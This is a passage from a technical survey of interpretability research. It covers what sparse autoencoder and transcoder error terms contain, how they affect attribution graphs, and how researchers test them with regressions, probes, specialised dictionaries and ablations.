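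Larger dictionaries have higher replacement scores, but they did slightly worse at predicting the direction of the changes and clearly worse at predicting their size. A higher replacement score therefore does not mean that the graph will predict interventions better. The researchers suspect that the predicted sizes are wrong because the local model doesn't recompute its normalisation denominators.

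A mechanism can pass an intervention test even when it carries little of the graph's total influence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) examines why Qwen-3 models write "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is". Using per-layer transcoders, Hanna and Ameisen found latents for "accountant" that were already active before the article. Setting these latents to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely on prompts where the model had wrongly chosen "a". Only a small proportion of the influence on the output flowed through them, probably because much of the rest went into predicting that an article comes next, which favours "a" and "an" alike. The effects became much weaker when all the other latents were frozen, so the "accountant" latents must act largely through later ones.

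*Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents graphs for Gemma 3 4B on prompts that combine images and text. The graphs include errors as nodes, but the replacement model's forward pass omits them, and the paper runs all its interventions on that replacement model. The results therefore show how the transcoders behave without any error terms, and the original model may respond differently.

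Hanna and colleagues' library recomputes the latents inside the patched range by default, so a change at one layer can affect the latents at the next. Ameisen and colleagues consider this less suitable for checking a graph, because reconstruction errors build up with repeated encoding and decoding. Anyone using the library to confirm an edge should probably switch to the constrained method, which keeps the MLP outputs in the range at their precomputed values.

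### Neuron graphs

The contributions of an MLP's neurons add up exactly to its output, so a graph made of them, like the verb agreement circuits of Arora and colleagues, needs no error nodes and has a replacement score of 1. However, each node then contains a nonlinearity, so the edges into a neuron rely on a linear approximation of its activation function, whereas the edges into a transcoder latent are exact once attention and normalisation are fixed.

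There are also far too many neurons to read. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 in every layer, and their activations are seldom exactly zero. A usable graph keeps only the most active neurons and counts the rest as error. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested the effect of leaving out the less active neurons. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, kept the k largest at each token, and compared these sparsified MLPs with transcoders that had the same number of active latents. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the sparsified MLPs, but TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of latents active, did not.

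Neurons and transcoders rank differently when they are compared by their effect on the model's output. Running Gemma 3 4B on only the top neurons gave a high KL divergence and an unexplained variance above 1. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to correct the MLP's sparsified output. This brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the unexplained variance stayed much higher than theirs. The neurons' larger error therefore changed the model's output less than the transcoders' smaller one.

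This comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly on the KL divergence itself, and the transcoders don't seem to have had a similar correction. Such a correction helped Karvonen's SAEs, so it probably would have helped the transcoders too.

The omitted part of a sparsified MLP is also easier to investigate than a transcoder's error, because it is a sum of known neurons, each with its own inputs. If the omitted part matters, a researcher can keep more neurons, find the ones responsible and trace them back towards the prompt. A transcoder's error is a single vector with no known components and no incoming edges. Neurons also need no training, whereas Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take more than 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

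The main drawback of using neurons instead of transcoder latents is that each node stands less clearly for one thing. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a judge model text excerpts that activated two different units and asked it which unit another excerpt belonged to. The judge did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when the excerpts covered the whole range. Neurons are worse still at narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", the researchers found the unit that best detected the phrase and looked at the text that activated it most. That text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for Gemma Scope latents and almost never for neurons.

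Many transcoder latents are close copies of neurons. Across 13 public transcoders, latents whose encoder and decoder both line up with a single neuron typically account for around half of the activations in late layers. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input alter the output, with the MLP's. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 for both the full transcoder and its neuron-like latents alone, but only about 0.05 for all the other latents.

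Those other latents improve the reconstruction, which moves influence from the error nodes to labeled nodes with incoming edges. But if the latents respond to input changes so differently from the MLP, some of these new edges may not correspond to anything in the model. The measurement covers only very small input changes, and nobody has checked whether ablating the same latents also gives misleading results.

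Similar doubts apply to cross-layer transcoders, though there is less evidence. In two small public transcoders of this kind, the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign that the cross-layer connections, which shorten the paths and raise the replacement score, are not faithful to the original model.

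## Finding out what an important error term contains

Ablating an error term can show that it matters, but not what it contains, so researchers have to study its contents indirectly. They can predict the error from the activation, change the dictionary and see what disappears from the error, train classifiers on the error, or check whether the dictionary already has latents for its contents that failed to fire.

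### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict. "Dark matter" is a common name for the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. They ran about 247,000 tokens of ordinary text through Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. They fitted two regressions on 150,000 of the activations and tested them on the rest:

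$$\lVert e \rVert^2 \approx a \cdot x, \qquad e \approx Bx$$

The vector a predicts the error's squared length, and the matrix B predicts the error itself. Engels and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the length and about half of the vector can be predicted this way. Across individual SAEs, the regressions explained 70 to 95% of the variance in length and 15 to 72% of the variance in the vector.

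An activation therefore contains information about how badly the SAE will reconstruct it. The full activation predicted the error's length much better than token identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length or the model's loss did, except in the first few layers, where token identity did best.

Shrinkage alone does not explain why the error vector can be predicted linearly from x. An SAE that returned 90% of every activation would leave an error of 0.1x, which is linear in x, but the predicted error would then point in the same direction as x. Its cosine similarity with x was only about 0.5. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but this can happen without any latent being too weak. If the error is at right angles to the reconstruction and holds 19% of the activation's squared length, the reconstruction has √0.81, or 90%, of the activation's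 length.

Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and e − Bx the nonlinear error. In the first worked example, with x = (3, 2, 1), neither decoder vector has a component along the third entry, so the error there always equals that entry. A matrix can copy the entry from x, so all of this error is linear. Suppose instead that a JumpReLU latent copies an entry only when it is above 1, and that the entry is 0, 0.5 or 1.5 equally often. The error is then 0, 0.5 or 0, respectively. The best straight-line prediction of the error from the entry explains less than 4% of the error's variance, so almost all of the error is nonlinear.

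The reconstruction depends only on the activation x, so the error does too, and a flexible enough regression on x could predict all of it. The error therefore contains nothing that x lacks, even where it is "nonlinear".

### Features not yet learned and introduced error

To explain the split, Engels and colleagues assume that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i y_i + \text{Dense}(x)$$

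Here y_i is the direction of feature i and w_i is its strength, which is usually zero. Dense(x) covers anything that a few directions can't represent, such as noise. If the SAE has learned only the m most common features, the error has three parts:

$$e = \sum_{i>m} w_i y_i + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x)$$

Introduced error is the difference between what the m learned features contribute and what the SAE outputs for them. It comes from latents that activate with the wrong strength, decoder vectors that point slightly the wrong way, and latents that fire or stay silent when they shouldn't.

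A linearly predictable error suggests features the autoencoder has not yet learned. If their directions are nearly perpendicular to those of the learned features, a matrix can keep the unlearned directions and discard the rest. The same assumption explains why the error's squared length is predictable. If a feature is either off or has a strength of 3, it adds 3 along its own direction and 9 to the squared length when it is on, so multiplying the first number by 3 gives the second. Engels and colleagues assume that error introduced by the autoencoder is not linear, because it depends on the encoder's thresholds.

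They checked this reading on artificial data. They treated SAE reconstructions, whose features are known, as activations and passed them through the same SAE again. They added noise before the SAE to imitate dense structure and noise to its output to imitate introduced error. Their estimates of the two correlated at 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise they had added. But a similar test on sums of random directions did not behave as expected, even without noise. Random noise added after the SAE is also unpredictable by construction, whereas real introduced error depends on the input activation.

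Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts can also misclassify a missing feature. Suppose activations have two entries, and the SAE has latents for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but can use only one at a time. A rarer third feature lies at (1, 1), which the SAE reconstructs as (1, 0), leaving an error of (0, 1). A linear regression that correctly predicts no error at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) must also predict none at (1, 1), so the missing feature's whole error counts as nonlinear. Superposition could make this common. Linear error may also not consist of missing sparse features, because dense structure that occupies its own directions is linear in x too.

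### Comparing the linear and nonlinear parts

Engels and colleagues ran several tests of whether the two parts differ. The most detailed tests used a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts are about the same size.

| Test | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance of a new SAE trained on this part | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Interpretability of the new SAE's latents | about 5 points higher | about 5 points lower |
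| Loss recovered by adding this part back to the reconstruction | in proportion to its size, or slightly more | in proportion to its size |
| Effect of a wider original SAE, middle layers | shrinks | stays about the same |

To score the interpretability of 1,000 latents from each new SAE, they gave Llama 3.1 70B the texts that activated each latent, asked for a description, and tested whether the description could predict which other texts activated it. In a separate test on 329 SAEs, the length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than the length of the linear error, as one would expect if the nonlinear error contained fewer sparse features.

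The differences are all in the same direction, but they are small. Both new SAEs left more than half of the variance unexplained, so the linear error isn't easy to decompose either. If it consisted mainly of ordinary features that the first SAE was too small to include, a second SAE would probably leave considerably less than 0.54 of the variance unexplained.

The loss test comes closest to an ablation of parts of the error. Engels and colleagues ran the model on x̂ + Bx, which drops the nonlinear error, and on x̂ + (e − Bx), which drops the linear error. Both parts recovered loss roughly in proportion to their size, so a researcher can't dismiss the harder-to-interpret part as noise that the model ignores. But the test used ordinary text and one site at a time, so it provides little evidence about any particular behaviour. A commenter on *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* proposed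 the same substitution for verb agreement, but nobody seems to have published it.

Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error. One of their results weakens this explanation somewhat, because it rules out the encoder's choices as the main source. They kept the decoder and the number of active latents unchanged, but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches for a good combination of latents for each activation. This lowered the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and barely changed the nonlinear part. The nonlinear error could still come from imperfect decoder vectors or from the limit on the number of active latents.

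They also tried to predict the error at layer 20 from the SAE outputs of earlier components, such as the MLP and attention outputs. These predictions explained 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and up to about 10% of the whole error. In circuit research, this would let us attribute a small part of an error node to known latents, but most of the node would remain unexplained.

### Making the dictionary wider or more specialised

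If an error contains features that the dictionary has no room for, a larger dictionary should absorb them. At a fixed number of active latents, widening the SAE reduces the linear error. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stays at about the same share of the activation's variance across several SAE sizes. At other layers it falls somewhat with width, but Gemma Scope has few SAEs there. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern on individual tokens.

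Larger SAEs mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and found that they could predict the larger SAE's squared error on each token well by multiplying the smaller SAE's by a single constant. The prediction got worse as the difference in width grew but remained good. In Gurnee's experiments on GPT-2 small, some tokens were also hard at every layer, so the difficulty seems to depend more on the token than on the particular dictionary.

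Engels and colleagues extrapolate from these SAEs and expect the total error to level off above the nonlinear error. If so, even a very wide SAE would leave some linear error, which would be consistent with their dense component. The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument because it assumes that both trends continue far beyond the widths anyone has trained.

Widening a general SAE is also an inefficient way to capture what one task needs, because many of the new latents represent finer versions of features that the smaller SAE already had. *Resurrecting the Salmon* instead trains SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, using about 50 million tokens of clinical text, mostly medical exam questions. The paper repeats the regressions of Engels and colleagues on these SAEs and on the general Gemma Scope SAEs. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a linear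 function of x predicted less of both the error's length and its direction. A general SAE thus seems to leave out linear structure that a specialised SAE of the same size has room for.

The results for the nonlinear error are harder to interpret. The paper reports that nonlinear error made up a higher share of the activation's variance for the clinical SAEs, although their total error was smaller. In an invented example, a general SAE leaves 0.30 of the variance unexplained, half of it nonlinear, while a clinical SAE leaves 0.20, of which 0.17 is nonlinear. Specialising would then have removed most of the linear error and slightly increased the nonlinear error. But the paper also describes the nonlinear error as smaller, so it is unclear whether specialising increased it or only made it a larger part of the total error.

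Inserting the clinical SAEs' reconstructions raised the model's loss less than inserting Gemma Scope's did, so at least some of the structure that had been in the error affected the output. The researchers did not ablate the error itself or test a circuit. The medical questions had a uniform format, which probably made their activations easier to reconstruct than those of ordinary text.

General SAEs can miss features that a model uses. Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their SAE with 34 million latents. *Resurrecting the Salmon* cites work in which SAEs trained on chat data had latents for refusing a request, but SAEs trained on general text did not.

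*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) gives a method that is well suited to examining an error term. The researchers freeze a general SAE, run it on text from one domain, and train a second SAE to reconstruct only the first one's error. The second SAE splits the error into labelled latents and a smaller remainder:

$$e = \sum_k g_k u_k + e'$$

where g_k is the activation of a new latent and u_k is its decoder vector. An experimenter can then ablate one new latent at a time while holding e′ and the original latents fixed. If ablating a few of them does most of the damage that removing e did, the error mattered because of features that the first dictionary had missed. If the damage only occurs when e′ is removed, the error's importance lies in something that a second sparse dictionary also failed to capture. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* uses the second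 SAE to improve coverage of a domain, but the same decomposition would work for verb agreement.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) works out which features an optimal dictionary can leave in its error. A feature can stay there if it varies widely while each latent is off. A feature usually can't stay there if it is a special case of one the dictionary already has. For example, if "labrador" is active only when "dog" is, an optimal dictionary with a latent for dogs has to fold the labrador direction into that latent. When the researchers applied this test to SAEs trained on web text, the clearest signs of missing features came from whitespace in code. An error that matters on code or unusually formatted prompts may therefore contain ordinary features that were rare in the training text.

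### Training probes on the error

A linear probe trained on the error vectors of many prompts can test whether they encode a specific property, such as whether a statement is true, without a new dictionary.

Tim Hua used such probes in the second half of *What is the functional role of SAE errors?*. He suspected that errors contain logical combinations of features. Theoretical work had found that an MLP with random weights can compute whether two features are both present and store the result in a third direction, nearly perpendicular to the directions of those features. A large model could contain huge numbers of these combinations, each so rare and weak that an SAE would be unlikely to learn it.

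Hua used statements such as "Alice: The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa". The statements vary in whether Alice is the speaker, whether they contain "not", and whether they are true. He tested these three basic properties and their three pairwise XORs. An XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, for example when Alice is speaking or the statement is true, but not both. He trained probes on the residual stream at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, on a Gemma Scope reconstruction of it, and on the error.

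Probes on the error detected the XORs more accurately than probes on the reconstruction, as the hypothesis predicted. But probes on the reconstruction were also very accurate, and probes on the error were more accurate on the three basic properties too, even compared with probes on the full residual stream. This was suspicious, because the SAE should have captured at least some of the information needed to detect these simple properties. Sam Marks suggested a simpler explanation for the XORs, that SAEs don't learn these directions because the directions mean nothing on their own.

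Hua then probed for many properties from an existing collection of datasets. When he trained the probes with AdamW, a standard optimiser for neural networks, those trained on the error again did better than those trained on the residual stream. When he used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, accuracy rose everywhere and the residual stream probes did best. He concluded that his AdamW settings had probably produced the error's earlier advantage.

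Vector length may explain why the comparison with AdamW favoured the error. Hua notes that his AdamW probes were sensitive to length, and that the error is about half as long as the residual stream. A probe on a vector half as long needs weights twice as large to give the same output. With the same learning rate and number of steps, probes on the error and the residual stream can therefore stop at different stages of fitting. A fair comparison needs an optimiser that finds the best weights for each input, or settings tuned separately for each.

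Hua also added the truth probes' directions to the model's activations to see whether they shifted its answer about whether a statement was true. The direction from the error changed the answer less than the other directions did. In another test, he added the six latents most relevant to the property back to the error and probed the sum, hoping to exclude irrelevant information. This worked no better than probing the residual stream.

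*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) compares probes trained to predict when GPT-2 small would fail at indirect-object identification. It scores each probe by its AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random failure above a random success.

| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best single latent | 0.839 |
| Top 50 latents | 0.920 |
| Top 100 latents | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 latents | 0.933 |
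| Residual stream, 768 numbers | 0.929 |

A classifier trained on all the latents does as well as one trained on the residual stream, which also includes the error, so the error probably adds no linear information about this outcome beyond what the latents contain. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* does not include a classifier trained on the error alone. That classifier might also do well, because the error and the latents can contain the same information.

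Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe detects. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example from a recurrent network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could read task variables from the network's internal states, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on its performance. Removing SAE latents lowered performance by about 3% on two of the tasks, and removing the latents ranked as most important did no more damage than removing random ones.

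To test whether the model uses a property encoded in the error term e, an experimenter can find a unit-length probe direction d for that property and replace e with e − (e·d)d while holding the latents fixed. If the output changes more than it does when random directions carrying the same amount of variance are removed from e, later layers depend on that component of the error. Removing d from the whole activation couldn't separate the error's effect from the latents' effect.

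### Latents that should have fired

A dictionary can have a latent for a feature and still leave the feature in the error if the latent doesn't fire. Comparing decoder vectors with known directions won't detect this.

Bal measured how often this happens in his toy model by checking, for each feature, the fraction of inputs containing it on which the matching latent fired. He trained one good SAE, limited to four active latents, and one deliberately degraded by allowing 13. In his original runs, 17 of the 22 best-matching latents in the degraded SAE never fired for their feature, compared with 2 of 22 in the good one.

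The 17 doesn't measure how often good matches stay silent, because few of that SAE's latents had a decoder vector close enough to their feature to count as a match, and Bal singles out only one silent latent that did. When he retrained both SAEs with a fully deterministic procedure, 18 of the 22 features in the degraded SAE had a good match, and 3 of those 18 latents never fired. On a different operating system, the counts were 19 and 4, while those for the good SAE didn't change. The frequency of silent matches in a toy model is therefore unstable, but in both versions a nearly perfect match could stay silent.

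Bal identifies two causes. The first is a latent shared by two opposite features, like features 1 and 8. Better training doesn't remove this cause, since a better SAE learns the shared axis more precisely. The second is competition in SAEs that keep only the strongest activations, where stronger latents can displace one with the right direction. That seems to happen mainly in poorly trained dictionaries, and tiny rounding differences between computers can change whether the latent fires.

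When a latent fails to fire for a feature, another latent may carry the feature instead, as in the absorption cases that Chanin and colleagues found. The error contains only the part of the feature that no active latent supplies.

To check whether the error contains features that inactive latents could represent, the experimenter can calculate e·v_j for every inactive latent, where e is the error and v_j is the latent's decoder direction. Turning on latent j with strength e·v_j would reduce the squared error by (e·v_j)², so a large positive value means the dictionary has a direction the encoder should have used. A large negative value suggests a feature pointing the opposite way, which this latent can't represent. For example, if v_j is (0, 0, 1) and the third entry of the activation is −2, the latent stays at zero, the error is (0, 0, −2), and e·v_j is −2.

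With many latents, some of these products will be large by chance. Among 16,000 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the best match would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with the error. A product well above 0.08 times the error's length is worth testing by removing only that component of the error and measuring how much of the full ablation's damage this causes.

This check is especially useful on prompts where the error matters, because the silent latent may already have a label, though that label may be unreliable. In Bal's audit of a GPT-2 small SAE, one latent was the closest match for 8 of the 83 concepts, among them astronomy, cryptography and law. A large product with a latent like that would be weak evidence of what the error contains.

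### Weighing the candidates

Researchers have proposed four main kinds of content for error terms. For each, evidence that the error term contains it is different from evidence that the model uses it. The name "dark matter" adds to the confusion. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that it covers several different quantities, including unexplained variance and the share of an attribution graph's paths that run through error nodes. That share depends on the graph as well as on the SAE.

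The best evidence about what the error term contains is for rare or unlearned features. Linear error shrinks as SAEs widen, and specialised SAEs learn medical concepts that general ones leave out. The evidence that these features matter is indirect but consistent, since adding back the linear error and specialising the SAE both reduce the damage to the model's loss. However, there is no published case where researchers found a missing feature in the error, gave it a latent, and showed that it caused the damage to a particular behaviour. Kutsyk and colleagues doubted that rare or unlearned features explain the error's effect on verb agreement, because the task is so common. Their alternative, that the error contains features spread over several layers, avoids this objection. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that such a feature doesn't by itself force an error at any one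 layer, because a dictionary could learn each layer's part as an ordinary direction.

**Dense or multi-dimensional structure** has the strongest causal evidence, but most of it concerns the activation as a whole. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) removed the subspace spanned by dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents than SAEs trained on the original activations or on activations with a subspace of ordinary latents removed. So the dense structure is in the model's activations and isn't created by SAE training.

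*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* describes a dense component that works alongside a sparse dictionary and absorbs this structure. The researchers then removed the component and compared the damage with the damage from other ablations.

| Removed from the residual stream | Effect on next-token loss | Effect on classifying MMLU questions by topic |
|---|---|---|
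| The dense component | 7.5 times higher | from 98.7% to chance |
| The top 24 principal components, which span nearly the same space | 2.8 times higher | not given |
| 787 sparse latents most aligned with the dense component | 2.9 times higher | not given |
| 2,048 latents aligned with the topics | not given | almost unchanged |

Models clearly depend on this structure. The paper concludes that ordinary dictionaries encode it redundantly over many latents, which means much of it is in the latents rather than the error. But if the researchers kept the error term when they ablated the latents, that term may still have carried some of the structure. Repeating the ablation without the error term would show how much.

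If an SAE missed structure with a few dimensions, such as the circular representations that earlier work found in Mistral and Llama models, that structure would mostly count as linear error. Features that don't fit into any linear subspace would count as nonlinear error. Researchers have found such features in small recurrent networks, but there is much less evidence that large language models use them.

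Logical combinations of features have the weakest support. Hua's results suggest that XORs are easier to detect in the error than in the reconstruction, but he trained those probes with AdamW, and the error's general advantage over the reconstruction disappeared with a better method. SAE training doesn't encourage learning arbitrary combinations, so finding them in the error would not be surprising. No experiment has shown that removing them changes the model's behavior. A straightforward test would be to choose a task that depends on a particular XOR, remove that XOR's direction from the error, and see whether performance falls.

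**Artefacts of the SAE** can have a large causal effect without containing anything the dictionary missed. In shrinkage, for example, the concept already has a latent and only its strength is wrong. Artefacts can also be large. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows mathematically that an SAE reduces the strength of features that share dimensions with many others, and that some of these features vanish from the dictionary. A feature that vanishes this way is missing from the dictionary, just like one that was too rare to be learned, so some artefacts are also missing features.

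*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) gives some evidence that SAE errors are not just artefacts specific to SAEs. It introduces Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers with a different structure from an SAE. In Pythia-160M, Lorsa and an SAE tended to make large errors on the same tokens. The researchers suggest that both have difficulty with features that are very rare, dense or nonlinear. However, both methods look for sparse solutions, so they could share artefacts caused by sparsity.

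Karvonen's linear correction is better evidence that artefacts affect the output, because it was applied only to the reconstruction yet recovered much of the gain from fine-tuning. An experimenter can apply the same idea to a single behaviour by refitting the strengths of the active latents, as Bal did in his toy model, and running the model on the new reconstruction without the error term. If the behaviour returns, the dictionary already had the right latents and the error mattered because their strengths were wrong. If it doesn't, the experimenter can add back the linear and nonlinear errors separately, and then the individual latents of a second SAE trained on the error.
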